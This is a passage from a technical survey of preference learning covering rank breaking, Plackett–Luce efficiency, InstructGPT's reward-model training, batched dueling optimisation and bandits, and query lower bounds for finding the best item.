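Their simulations also show roughly what happens when utilities differ. They generated rankings of 1,024 items and split them into sets of k, which kept the total number of items read constant as k varied. When all utilities were equal, separate pairs gave about four times the squared error of one long ranking. The formula predicts this, since a pair provides half a comparison's worth of information per item read and a very long ranking provides almost two. When utilities ranged from −2 to 2, the factor was about six, probably because many random pairs are lopsided and reveal little. The change is small for V, W and X. A full ranking is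 worth about 2.4 of the three possible pairs at their actual utilities, compared with 2.3 if the drafts were equally good.

### What rank breaking loses

A learner that breaks a ranking into pairs uses it less efficiently. If it also treats the pairs as independent, it will overestimate its accuracy. Both effects follow from the number of wins an item gets in the pairs derived from a full ranking.

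At equal utilities an item is equally likely to land in any place. Its number of wins is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to k − 1, and the variance of that number is (k² − 1)/12. If its k − 1 comparisons were independent coin flips, the variance would be (k − 1)/4. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{(k^2-1)/12}{(k-1)/4}=\frac{k+1}{3}.$$

With equal weights on all pairs, the rank-breaking estimate depends on the rankings only through these win counts, so the independent-pairs formula understates its variance by the same factor, which is 1.7 for rankings of four and 3.3 for rankings of nine. Zhao and Xia's general variance formula, which allows for dependent pairs, gives the same result in this case. If the learner uses the independent-pairs formula, a nominal 95% confidence interval would contain the true value only about 87% of the time at k = 4 and 72% at k = 9. The learner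 can correct this by treating each ranking, rather than each pair, as one observation when estimating the error, for example by resampling whole rankings.

Dividing the number of derived pairs by this factor shows how much information equal-weight rank breaking extracts:

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\div\frac{k+1}{3}=\frac{3k(k-1)}{2(k+1)} .$$

When a ranking of four items is split into pairs, it gives as much information as 3.6 independent comparisons, compared with 3.8 under the Plackett–Luce loss, an efficiency of 94%. The efficiency is 88% for nine items and falls towards 75% as the number of items k grows. At 75% efficiency, the learner needs a third more rankings to match the accuracy of the Plackett–Luce loss. The table lists the results at equal utilities, including those for partial rankings.

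| Answer | Derived pairs | Worth in independent pairs | Extracted by equal-weight rank breaking | Factor by which variance is understated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Full ranking of 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Top 2 of 5 | 7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Winner of 9 | 8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Top 3 of 9 | 21 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Full ranking of 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 3.3 |

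Rank breaking loses nothing with winner feedback and very little with short top-m lists. The error from treating the pairs as independent is worst when the labeller picks one winner from a large set, because that single choice generates all the pairs.

Splitting a full ranking into pairs loses efficiency because every pair gets equal weight. A choice from nine items produces eight pairs and a choice from the last two produces one, but the first choice carries less than twice as much information. Giving each pair a weight of 2/r, where r is the number of items still in contention, reproduces the Plackett–Luce gradient exactly at equal utilities. Khetan and Oh recommend similar weights, equal to one divided by the number of items below the winner. At equal utilities, those weights recover about 97% of the information in a ranking of four or nine items and 99% in a ranking of 128. Khetan and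 Oh also simulated top-m rankings from sets of 128 items with unequal utilities, and found no visible difference in accuracy between their weighted pairs and the full likelihood.

Zhao and Xia did find a difference, using full rankings of ten items with utilities spread between 0 and 5. With large numbers of rankings, Khetan and Oh's weights were the fastest of three methods but the least accurate. Putting extra weight on pairs with similar utilities was slower but more accurate, and a method based on the full likelihood was the slowest and most accurate. At k = 4 the choice of weights hardly matters, since equal weights already reach 94%. Equal weights also remain valid under Gaussian noise.

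In contrast, Lee and colleagues found that the rank-breaking loss outperformed the Plackett–Luce loss in experiments with their reward-learning algorithm. The algorithm also uses the loss to decide which answers to show next. This requires approximating an average over possible rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss, but no approximation with the rank-breaking loss. This difference may explain the result.

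### Keeping only independent pairs

A learner can avoid the dependence by keeping only pairs that have no item in common. Hajek and colleagues split a full ranking of k items into k/2 such pairs (rounded down) and note that their results are independent under Plackett–Luce. The model is equivalent to giving each item an independent random score and having the labeller sort the scores, so the result of V against W depends on different scores from the result of X against Y.

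The learner has to choose the pairs by item, before it uses the ranking. If it instead pairs by rank, first place with second and third with fourth, it selects close contests, and the estimate is biased in the same way as with neighbours.

Splitting a ranking into disjoint pairs keeps the comparisons independent but discards much of the information. A ranking of four items carries as much information as 3.8 independent pairs but yields only two disjoint ones, and a ranking of nine carries as much as 12.3 but yields four. In very long rankings, about three quarters of the information goes unused. Hajek and colleagues prove that, when items are assigned at random, the error still shrinks at the best possible rate apart from a logarithmic factor, but this guarantee ignores constants, and here the constant is about four. Disjoint pairs make sense when a method strictly requires independent data.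 Otherwise it is better to keep all the pairs and correct the error estimate.

### How InstructGPT used its rankings

The developers of InstructGPT used rankings of four to nine answers to speed up the collection of comparisons, and they trained the reward model on all the derived pairs. At first they shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. Shuffling spreads those pairs over as many as eight separate updates, so one pass through the pairs amounts to several passes through the answers.

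They stopped the overfitting, and improved accuracy on held-out comparisons, by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training element. The model then scores each answer once and reuses the score in every pair that includes it. For nine answers this takes nine evaluations, instead of the 72 needed to score both sides of 36 separate pairs. The pairs are still not independent, so at equal utilities the 2,304 derived pairs in a full batch are worth about 790 separate comparisons, and the rank-breaking loss extracts the equivalent of about 690.

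The InstructGPT loss also divides each prompt's total by its number of pairs, so a ranking of nine counts as much as a ranking of four. Based on information alone, it should count three times as much (10.8 against 3.6). Hajek and colleagues use a milder correction, dividing by k − 1. This makes each ranking's total weight proportional to k, so a ranking of nine counts 2.25 times as much as a ranking of four.

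Lee and colleagues (2025) describe rank breaking as the approach in current language-model training, but they cite only InstructGPT as an example. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta instead collected single pairs, mainly to cover a wider variety of prompts. The equivalence figures don't account for prompt variety, because they compare a ranking of four answers with 3.8 pairs drawn from the same four answers. Pairs collected separately could come from several prompts, which may make them more useful for training a reward model that has to score answers to prompts it has never seen.

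## Asking many pairs at once

A learner that asks about a batch of pairs waits only once for all the answers. The time saved is easiest to calculate when the options are points in a space of d dimensions, such as the settings of d dials, and the learner wants the point that minimises a function f. In the multiway paper, Saha and colleagues solve this problem with Batched-NGD (for normalised gradient descent), an extension of the single-pair method that Saha, Koren and Mansour introduced in *Dueling Convex Optimization* (2021).

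### One round of Batched-NGD

The learner keeps track of a current point w and of the best point it has visited so far. Each round has five steps.

1. The learner draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each a vector of length one.
2. For each direction it asks which of two opposite points, w + γuᵢ and w − γuᵢ, has the lower cost, where γ is a very small distance. These B comparisons form the batch.
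3. It turns each direction to point towards the costlier of the two points. The signed direction gᵢ is uᵢ if w + γuᵢ costs more, and −uᵢ otherwise.
4. It averages the signed directions and moves w the opposite way, by the average times a step size η. If this takes w outside the permitted region, the learner moves it to the nearest point inside.
5. It compares the new w with the best point so far and keeps the better one.

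Suppose the cost is the squared distance from the origin, w is (3, 4), and the two random directions are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Moving along the first lowers the cost, so the learner reverses it to (−0.6, 0.8). Moving along the second raises the cost, so the learner keeps it. The average is (0.1, 0.7), which is 29 degrees away from the steepest uphill direction. With η = 1, the new point is (2.9, 3.3), and the cost falls from 25 to 19.3.

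The comparison in step 5 has to wait for the answers to the batch, but it doesn't need a separate round. The next batch depends only on w, so the learner can send the comparison with that batch. The comparison is necessary because the convergence proof shows only that some point along the way comes within ε of the minimum, and that point may not be the last.

### Why the number of rounds falls, and where the gain stops

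In high dimensions, a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the gradient. Once the learner has given it the right sign, its component along the gradient is about 0.8/√d, and its sideways component has almost full length. With d = 100, these are about 0.08 and nearly 1. Averaging B signed directions keeps the component along the gradient at about 0.8/√d, because all of them share it. The sideways components point in unrelated directions, so they partly cancel, and their average has a length of about 1/√B.

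This determines how fast w approaches the minimum x*. Assume f is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. While the cost at w is still more than ε above the minimum, one step gives, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\|w_{\text{new}}-x^*\|^2\ \le\ \|w-x^*\|^2-2\eta\,\frac{0.8}{\sqrt d}\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\beta}}+\eta^2\left(\frac1B+\frac1d\right).$$

This leaves out a small error from comparing points a distance γ away from w. The middle term is the progress, which doesn't depend on B. The last term is the penalty for moving in an imperfect direction. Its 1/B part comes from the length of the individual directions, and its 1/d part from the overlap between them. Two random directions are nearly orthogonal, and even after the learner chooses their signs, their expected inner product is at most 1/d. If the directions were all the same, the last term would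 stay near η² for any B, and a batch would achieve no more than one comparison.

A smaller last term allows a longer step. With the best step size, the squared distance falls by an amount of order Bε/(dβ) per round as long as B ≤ d. If the squared distance is at most D at the start, the number of rounds is

$$T=O\!\left(\frac{d\beta D}{B\varepsilon}\right).$$

The last line of the printed proof sketch has the batch size on the wrong side of the fraction, but the theorem and the preceding line have it in the right place.

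Once B exceeds d, the 1/d part dominates and larger batches barely reduce the last term. At B = d, the sideways component of the average is about as long as the uphill component. The learner's progress is then within a constant factor of what it would be if it knew the gradient direction exactly, in which case it would need order βD/ε rounds. The table evaluates the inequality at d = 100, ε = 0.01 and β = D = 1, using the exact expected overlap (about 0.64/d) instead of the 1/d bound.

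| Pairs in a batch | Rounds | Comparisons in batches | Total with step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,800 | 7,800 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 830 | 8,300 | 9,100 |
| 100 | 130 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 58,000 | 58,000 |
| Exact gradient direction | 50 | | |

These figures assume a labeller who never makes mistakes, and the constants in the published proof are about a thousand times larger, so the pattern matters more than the totals. Batches of ten cut the number of rounds by a factor of more than nine, but labellers answer slightly more batch comparisons than they would with single pairs. Batching therefore saves waiting time, while the labelling work stays of order dβD/ε until B exceeds d and then grows. Batching reduces labelling only in step 5, which adds one comparison per round and so doubles the work when each batch holds a single pair.

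When labellers make mistakes at a fixed rate ν, Saha and colleagues repeat every comparison until a majority vote is reliable. The calculation above suggests that the batch itself would need fewer comparisons if the extra questions were used on new directions instead. Random flips multiply the uphill component by 1 − 2ν and leave the sideways component unchanged, so the learner needs 1/(1 − 2ν)² times as many comparisons as it would without errors. At ν = 0.1 that is 1.6 times as many, while a vote of three triples the number. Adding pairs to a batch also remains useful for longer, up to about d/(1 − 2ν)² pairs. Only step 5 still needs repeated comparisons, because a single wrong answer there can discard the best point.

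A fixed error rate is a strong assumption here. With the values in the table, the theorem's γ is below one billionth, so a person would see no difference between the two points. Under a model such as Bradley–Terry, the answers would be nearly random, especially near the minimum, and the rates would be slower.

### The strongly convex case

The rate improves if f is also α-strongly convex, which implies that f(x) exceeds the minimum by at least α/2 times the squared distance from x to x*. Any point where f is within ε of its minimum is therefore at a squared distance of at most 2ε/α from x*.

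The learner uses this fact by working in phases. It runs Batched-NGD with a loose target, then restarts from the point it found with a target half as large, and so on. The bound D on the squared distance also halves from one phase to the next, so D/ε stays constant and every phase takes the same number of rounds. About log₂(α/ε) phases are enough, and the total is

$$T=O\!\left(\frac{d\beta}{B\alpha}\left(\log_2\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}+D\right)\right),\qquad B\le d .$$

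Tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds about seven phases. For a function that is only smooth, the same change multiplies the bound on rounds by 100. Batching again divides the number of rounds by the batch size, but the total number of comparisons stays of the same order.

### A lower bound from counting answers

No method can do much better than this dependence on d, ε and B, which we can show by counting the answers a labeller could give. Suppose f is the squared distance from an unknown point x* in a ball of radius one, and the labeller never errs. The learner succeeds if its final choice lies within √ε of x*. We pick candidate positions for x* that are all more than 2√ε apart, so no final choice can succeed for two of them.

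At least (1/(2√ε))^d candidates fit into the unit ball. Once no more fit, the balls of radius 2√ε around the candidates cover the unit ball, and each of these smaller balls has (2√ε)^d times the unit ball's volume.

If a round has A possible answers, those answers divide the remaining candidates into at most A groups. In the worst case x* is in the largest group, so at least 1/A of the candidates survive the round. The learner cannot stop safely while two or more remain, which gives

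$$T\ \ge\ \frac{d\,\log_2\!\big(1/(2\sqrt\varepsilon)\big)}{\log_2 A}.$$

The numerator is of order d·log(1/ε), and the form of feedback affects only A, the number of possible answers to a query. A batch of B pairs has at most 2^B possible answers, so log₂ A is at most B. A is k for winner feedback, k! for a full ranking, and k!/(k − m)! for a top-m ranking. At d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the numerator is 232, which gives the following bounds.

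| Answer in each round | Possible answers | Minimum rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2 | 233 |
| Winner of 9 | 9 | 74 |
| Top 3 of 9 | 504 | 26 |
| Batch of 12 pairs | 4,096 | 20 |
| Full ranking of 9 | 362,880 | 13 |

A full ranking of nine items implies 36 pairwise comparisons, but it has fewer possible answers than a batch of 19 unrelated pairs. The bound still holds when questions are chosen at random, apart from a small correction for the allowed failure probability δ. Labelling errors raise the bound. If each label is flipped with probability 0.1, a comparison carries at most 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, so the bounds for pairs and batches nearly double.

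Saha and colleagues prove the bounds for batches and winners by adapting an argument from *Dueling Optimization with a Monotone Adversary* (Blum, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). They needed a different argument from that of Jamieson and colleagues, whose earlier bound relies on noise and so does not cover a labeller who never errs.

Their printed proof contains a mistake that is easy to repair. They bound the packing number, the largest number of points that fit into the ball at a given separation, from above by (3/ε)^d, and conclude that the learner has to keep querying until (3/ε)^d/2^T falls to one. But an upper bound on the number of surviving candidates doesn't show that more than one survives. The proof needs a lower bound on the packing number, and the standard one, (1/ε)^d, gives the result they state. In the proof for winners, they also write that a query removes at most 1/k of the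 candidates, but the argument requires that at least 1/k remain.

For strongly convex functions, Batched-NGD matches the bound for batches in d, B and ε, up to B = d. Battling-NGD matches the bound for winners, and gains a factor of only log k from showing k points. For full rankings, a learner can show k/2 opposite pairs together and run Batched-NGD on the answers, but this falls short of the bound by a factor of about log k.

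For functions that are smooth but not strongly convex, there is a large gap between the upper and lower bounds. Batched-NGD needs order d/(Bε) rounds, while the best lower bound is d·log(1/ε)/B, from the counting argument. At d = 100, ε = 0.0001 and B = 1, these are 1,000,000 and about 1,300, ignoring constants. Saha and colleagues leave open whether a lower bound of order d/ε holds.

A lower bound of order d/ε cannot hold for every ε when the labeller never errs. With about d·log(1/ε) comparisons near one point, the learner can find the gradient direction there accurately enough to rule out the half of the space on the uphill side. If each cut passes through the centre of gravity of the remaining region, the learner needs on the order of d·log(1/ε) cuts. The total is roughly d² comparisons times logarithmic factors, which is less than d/ε once ε is far below 1/d, so the bound could apply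 only to larger ε.

### What it costs to choose questions in advance

The counting bound treats a thousand answers in one round the same as a thousand answers one after another. In practice, a learner that has seen earlier answers can ask better questions. Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?*, measure this advantage for the problem of finding the gradient direction at a single point to within an angle of ε radians, with probability at least ¾. They count items read, so a comparison of two opposite points costs two. With T rounds, the number required is of order

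$$d\,T\left(\varepsilon^{-1/T}-1\right).$$

A one-dimensional version shows where this formula comes from. To locate a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 in a single round, the learner has to test 99 thresholds. With two rounds, it can test nine thresholds to find the right tenth, then nine more inside that tenth, for a total of 18. In general, each of the T rounds must narrow the range by a factor of ε^(−1/T), which takes ε^(−1/T) − 1 thresholds, and the formula multiplies this by the number of dimensions. At d = 100 and ε = 0.01, which is about half a degree, the formula gives the following values, ignoring constants.

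| Rounds | Items read |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 |
| 2 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 865 |
| 8 | 623 |
| No limit | 460 |

Adding a second round cuts the work by more than four fifths, and rounds after the fourth can save less than half of what remains. Someone who can run only a few rounds therefore loses little compared with a fully sequential search.

The result applies to quadratic functions whose curvature is nearly the same in every direction but may be extremely large compared with the gradient. Comparing two opposite points cancels the curvature exactly. Strong curvature can hide the effect of the gradient when comparing points from different pairs, so ranking the full batch improves on comparing each pair separately by at most a constant factor. Rankings can do much better when the variation in curvature between directions is small relative to the gradient.

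Batched-NGD avoids the large number of comparisons in the first row because it takes each step without first finding an accurate direction. With batches of d = 100 pairs, the direction averaged from a batch is typically about 51 degrees from the true gradient, but the algorithm takes a step and collects a new batch at the new point. The total number of comparisons starts to climb only when batches exceed about d pairs, because the next step doesn't need the extra accuracy.

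Pan and colleagues compared complete optimisation methods on two ridge-regression tasks, which fit a linear formula to data with a penalty on large coefficients. On the first task, predicting aerofoil noise, their method ranked large batches and used 489 points in 16 rounds, leaving 0.031 per cent of the initial gap. A method that tries one step in each direction along a random line left 0.0014 per cent after the same number of points, but took 244 rounds. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, left 0.0016 per cent after 487 points and 54 rounds. When the limit was 16 rounds, the batch method did better than both. The methods differ in more than their number of rounds, so the results don't isolate the value of adaptivity, but they agree with the theory that a moderate number of rounds provides most of that value.

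### Batches for a fixed list

A similar trade-off holds when the learner chooses from a list of n items. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) studies a learner that is penalized for showing bad options while it searches. For instance, a search engine can mix the results of two ranking formulas on one page and treat users' clicks as votes for one formula or the other. Every test of a poor formula gives someone worse results.

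Each comparison adds the average of the two items' shortfalls to the regret. An item's shortfall is the probability that the best item beats it, minus ½. Among the five drafts in the running example, the best draft, V, beats W with probability 0.67 and Z with probability 0.94. Comparing W with Z therefore adds (0.17 + 0.44)/2, or about 0.30, and comparing V with itself adds nothing.

Their simplest algorithm compares every pair of items q times in the first batch and drops any item that clearly loses to another. It compares every remaining pair about q² times in the second batch, q³ times in the third, and so on. If the learner will make N comparisons in T rounds, it sets q = N^(1/T). Provided that one item beats all the others, the expected regret is at most of order

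$$\frac{n^2\,N^{1/T}\log N}{\Delta},$$

where Δ is the smallest non-zero shortfall. The factor N^(1/T) is the price of working in batches. For a million comparisons it is 1,000 with two rounds, 100 with three and 10 with six. By fourteen rounds it is below 3, and about log N rounds are enough to match the best sequential bounds apart from logarithmic factors. The researchers also prove a lower bound of order nN^(1/T)/(T²Δ), so no algorithm can avoid a steep cost when there are very few rounds.

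Comparing all pairs is unnecessary when the win probabilities follow a consistent order. Agarwal and colleagues assume that an item beats one far below it in the ranking at least as reliably as one just below it, and that its advantage over the lower item is no larger than the sum of the advantages in between. Bradley–Terry satisfies both conditions. The learner can then compare every item with a reference group of about √n items picked at random. For n = 100, each batch covers roughly 1,000 pairings instead of 4,950. Another version first finds the best item in the reference group and compares the others only with it. This reduces the n² in the regret bound to n, but adds a factor of T and roughly doubles the number of rounds.

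Without those two conditions, the n² remains no matter how many batches the learner uses, while the best sequential algorithms have regret of order n·log N. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022), by the same three researchers, addresses this difference.

### Batches when preferences change

The preferences themselves may also shift from one round to the next. Saha, Theobald and Efroni, in *Dueling in the Dark*, a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, consider utilities that are linear in d dimensions and may change in the least favourable way. The learner tries to keep its total regret small compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. With one pair per round, the regret after T rounds is of order d√T, apart from logarithmic factors. With batches of B pairs it is

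$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt T}{\sqrt{\min(B,d)}}\right).$$

Batching reduces the number of rounds by the same factor here as in Batched-NGD, even though regret falls only with the square root of B. When B ≤ d, an average regret of ε per round requires T of order d²/(Bε²). Doubling the batch therefore halves the number of rounds and leaves the total number of comparisons at order d²/ε². The gain again stops at B = d.

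The poster's abstract calls this "multi-way" feedback, but it means B separate pairs. It doesn't include a way to convert a top-m ranking into a batch. A learner with rankings could use the disjoint pairs described earlier as its batch, though a top-m ranking may leave some of those pairs undecided. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to convex losses and to benchmarks that change over time.

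### Choosing which pairs go into a batch

Random directions work well when the learner can compare any two points. An agent that learns by acting, such as a robot, can only offer comparisons between trajectories, the records of what it did and what happened. The learner would gain almost no new information from many of those comparisons. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect a pool of trajectory pairs, then use experimental design to choose which to send to the labeller.

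They describe each trajectory by d features and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of those features. If x is the difference between the features of two trajectories, then a comparison of the two gives information about the weights in the direction of x. The learner adds up this information in a matrix V, to which each comparison contributes xxᵀ. The determinant of V grows as the remaining uncertainty shrinks, and one more comparison multiplies it by

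$$1+x^\top V^{-1}x .$$

Suppose there are two features, V starts as the identity matrix, and the learner has already chosen a pair with difference (2, 0). Another pair with the same difference would multiply the determinant by 1.8, while a pair with difference (0, 2) would multiply it by 5. The learner picks the pair with difference (0, 2) and keeps adding whichever pair raises the determinant most. It stops once the determinant is as large as it would be if the labeller had judged every pair in the pool once. This greedy selection achieves at least 63 per cent of the largest possible gain in the logarithm of the determinant.

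The learner also uses the determinant to decide when to send a batch. It collects trajectories without asking for any preferences until the determinant, computed with the pooled pairs included, has grown by a chosen factor since the last batch. The number of batches therefore grows logarithmically with the number of pairs collected. With ten features, 10,000 pairs and a growth factor of two, the bound is about 100 batches if the feature-scale constants equal one. The regret bound stays within a constant factor of the bound for asking after every pair.

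Schlaginhaufen and colleagues believe theirs is the first online method of this kind to allow parallel questions, even for dueling bandits, but Agarwal and colleagues had already done this for bandits in 2022. The newer contribution is choosing informative pairs when the learner can't construct them freely. This doesn't reduce the number of queries in the worst case, because any method with regret of order √T, where T is the number of pairs collected, must ask order T questions on some problems.

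Selecting pairs can still help on easier problems. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the researchers compared three versions of their method: one that asked about every pair as it arrived, one that sent the same pairs in batches, and one that selected pairs for each batch. All three performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Over ten runs, the version with selection reached the highest reward and asked far fewer questions than the others. The preferences came from the simulator's own reward function, so the experiment doesn't show how well selection works with human labellers.

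## Finding the best item in a fixed list

Batches reduce waiting time but leave the labelling work much the same. Rankings can also reduce the labelling, and this reduction is easiest to measure when the learner chooses from a fixed list of n items. In each query the learner shows k items, which it may select using earlier answers, and a Plackett–Luce labeller returns either the winner or a top-m ranking. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must choose an item that would beat the best item with probability more than 1/2 − ε, or more than 40 per cent of the time when ε = 0.1.

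For this task, Saha and Gopalan prove that in the worst case every algorithm needs at least the following number of queries, apart from a constant factor:

$$\text{winners: }\ \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta\qquad\qquad\text{top-}m\text{ rankings: }\ \frac{n}{m\,\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$$

Neither formula depends on k, the size of the set. A labeller who picks the best of fifty items helps the learner no more, in order of magnitude, than one who picks the better of two. The learner needs fewer queries when the labeller ranks more of the top items in each set. With n = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give about 30,000 queries if the labeller picks only the winner and 6,000 if the labeller ranks the top five, ignoring constants.

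The algorithms in the same paper nearly reach these figures. When every set has exactly k items, the best algorithm's query count has ln(k/δ) where the lower bound has ln(1/δ). At k = 10, these terms are 5.3 and 3.0. For winner feedback, an algorithm called Halving-Battle removes this gap if the learner may sometimes show fewer than k items. Halving-Battle doesn't carry over to top-m rankings, which need at least m items on show. Saha and Gopalan conjecture that ln(k/δ) is necessary when every set has exactly k items.

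### A tournament of groups

Their algorithm Divide-and-Battle runs a knockout between groups. With 100 items, sets of ten and top-five rankings, it works as follows.

1. The learner splits the list into ten groups of ten.
2. It shows each group to the labeller t times and collects t top-five rankings.
3. It breaks each ranking into derived pairs and works out, for every two items in the group, what share of their contests each one won.
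4. It keeps one item from each group, whose share against every other member is at least ½ minus a small allowance.
5. It forms new groups from the items it kept, tightens the allowance and repeats until one item remains. Here the ten group winners make up a single final group.

The number of repeats, t, must grow in proportion to k/m. Over t queries the labeller fills mt places in the rankings, so the item that appears most often must appear at least mt/k times. The learner therefore has at least mt/k results from which to estimate that item's share against any rival. If the learner shows a group of ten items 1,000 times, the most frequent winner has won at least 100 times, whereas the item most often in the top five has appeared there at least 500 times. Since there are n/k groups, the first stage takes on the order of (n/k) × (k/m) = n/m queries.

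The winner of each group can be slightly worse than the group's best item, so each stage may lose some quality. In the proof, the allowed loss starts at ε/8 and shrinks by a quarter each stage, so the stages before the last lose at most ε/2 in total, and the last stage may lose another ε/2. Smaller allowed losses require more repeated queries per group, but each stage has only about 1/k as many groups as the one before, so the first stage uses most of the queries.

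These small allowances make the algorithm use a very large number of queries. In the example, its pseudocode prescribes about 670,000 rankings for each of the ten groups in the first stage. Trace-the-Best, a simpler algorithm from the same paper, keeps one running champion and tests it against k − 1 new items at a time. It needs fewer queries on any list of realistic size because its constants are much smaller, even though its bound has a worse logarithmic factor, ln(n/δ). The table gives the number of queries Trace-the-Best prescribes for the same task, with all constants included.

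| Answer | Queries | Items read |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 328,000 | 657,000 |
| Winner of 10 | 182,000 | 1,825,000 |
| Top 5 of 10 | 36,500 | 365,000 |
| Full ranking of 10 | 18,200 | 182,000 |

Asking for the best of ten items instead of the better of two reduces the number of queries here by a factor of 1.8, because the champion takes up one place in ten instead of one in two. One such query is also equivalent to 1.8 independent pairs when the items are equally good. But the labeller reads nearly three times as many items in total as with pairs. Top-five rankings reduce both the number of queries and the number of items read.

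### Why larger sets don't help winners

The proof of the lower bound uses a set of lists that are hard to tell apart. An item's weight is the exponential of its utility. At ε = 0.1, the base list has one item of weight 1.5 and 99 items of weight 1. The heavier item beats each of the others exactly 60 per cent of the time, so it is the only acceptable answer.

Suppose we raise one of the other items, a, from 1 to 2.25. Item a then beats the former best 60 per cent of the time and is the only acceptable answer. There are 99 such alternative lists, one for each choice of a. A learner that is right on all of them with probability 0.95 must collect enough evidence on the base list to rule out every alternative.

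The measure of evidence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which an answer favours the true list over the alternative on a logarithmic scale. Ruling out one alternative takes at least ln(1/(2.4δ)), or 2.12 at δ = 0.05. A query that leaves out a contributes nothing, since both lists give the same answers. A query that includes a contributes at most

$$\frac1k\left(R-\frac1R\right)^2,\qquad R=\frac{\tfrac12+\varepsilon}{\tfrac12-\varepsilon}=1.5 .$$

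The factor 1/k arises because a wins only about one query in k, and the learner finds out little about a when another item wins. A larger set tests more alternatives at once but provides proportionally less evidence on each, so the total evidence per query is at most (1.5 − 0.67)² = 0.69, regardless of k. Ruling out 99 alternatives takes 99 × 2.12 = 210 units of evidence, so the learner needs at least 302 queries.

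That figure is far below the 182,000 prescribed by Trace-the-Best, and the 30,000 from the formula without constants lies in between. The theory therefore predicts how the number of queries changes with n, m and ε much better than it predicts the number itself, so simulation is a better way to set a query budget.

The evidence in a ranking, like its Fisher information, adds up over the m choices. For second place, only k − 1 items are left to test, but each is slightly more likely to be chosen, so the limit on their total evidence stays at 0.69. Each further place up to m adds the same amount, so the minimum number of queries falls by a factor of m.

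The factor of m slightly overstates the gain when m is close to k. If the items are equally good, ranking the top five of ten gives 4.8 times as much information as identifying only the winner, close to the predicted factor of five. Ranking all ten gives only 7.9 times as much, because the last few choices are between very few items and the final place involves no choice.

Saha and Gopalan also give a quicker explanation, that naming one of k items takes only about log k bits. This would still allow a saving of log k. But when the items are nearly equal, most of those bits are random, and the evidence argument shows that even that saving disappears.

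### When a longer ranking stops helping

These are worst-case results, and the worst case is a list of near-ties. In their 2019 paper, Saha and Gopalan give a bound that depends on the list itself. Scale the weights so that the best item has weight 1, and let Δᵢ be the amount by which item i falls short of it. To find the single best item with top-m rankings, their algorithm needs, apart from logarithmic factors, on the order of

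$$\frac{\Theta}{k}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\max\left(1,\ \frac{1}{m\,\Delta_i^2}\right)$$

queries, where Θ is the sum of the k largest weights.

The algorithm, PAC-Wrapper, works in phases with a tolerance that halves each time. In each phase it finds a reference item that is probably within the tolerance of the best and places it in every group alongside k − 1 of the remaining items. It then discards any item that wins too small a share of its contests with the reference. This removes weak items in the early phases, so only items close to the best need many queries.

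Longer rankings stop reducing an item's term, max(1, 1/(mΔᵢ²)), once m reaches 1/Δᵢ². An item with Δᵢ = 0.5 contributes 4 when m = 1 and 1 when m = 4 or m = 16. An item with Δᵢ = 0.1 contributes 100 when m = 1, and its contribution keeps falling until m = 100. For a list with one best item, nine close rivals of weight 0.9 and ninety weaker items of weight 0.5, the sum changes with m as follows.

| Places returned (m) | Nine close rivals | Ninety weaker items | Sum |
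|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 360 | 1,260 |
| 2 | 450 | 180 | 630 |
| 4 | 225 | 90 | 315 |
| 8 | 113 | 90 | 203 |
| 16 | 56 | 90 | 146 |

Doubling m halves the sum up to m = 4. Going from 4 to 8 reduces it by only 36 per cent, and going from 8 to 16 by 28 per cent, because the weaker items no longer benefit from a larger m.

Some minimum number of queries is unavoidable, since the learner can't reject an item it has hardly ever shown. The lower bound in the same paper includes a term of (n/k)·ln(1/δ), which does not shrink as m grows. For 100 items in sets of 20, this term is about 15 queries, much less than the minimum in the algorithm's bound. A better algorithm might therefore keep reducing the number of queries on this list as rankings grow longer than m = 4.

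In Saha and Gopalan's simulations with Plackett–Luce answers, averaged over 50 runs per setting, doubling m roughly halved the number of queries, as the theory predicts for close contests. Once ε fell below the smallest Δ in the list, PAC-Wrapper's query count stopped growing, while Divide-and-Battle's kept growing in proportion to 1/ε².

When each query returns only the winner, the benefit of larger sets depends on the factor Θ/k. If the best item has weight 1 and all the others 0.01, going from pairs to sets of ten lowers this factor from 0.505 to 0.109, because the best item wins nearly every time and each win counts against nine others. If the others have weight 0.99, the factor only falls from 0.995 to 0.991, so larger sets help very little. Someone who expects an obvious winner can therefore use far fewer queries by asking for the best of a large set, although finding an obvious winner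 takes few queries even with pairs.

Some learners have a fixed budget of Q queries instead of a target δ. The 2019 paper's algorithm for this case spreads the budget evenly over the groups and keeps the better half of each. Its upper bound on the chance of error and the matching lower bound depend on m and Q only through the product mQ. So 200 top-five rankings give the same guarantee as 1,000 queries that return only the winner.

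### Ranking the whole list

Sorting all n items costs surprisingly little more than finding the best one. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, prove that the number of queries is of order

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac n\delta\ \text{ with winners}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n}{m\,\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac n\delta\ \text{ with top-}m\text{ rankings.}$$

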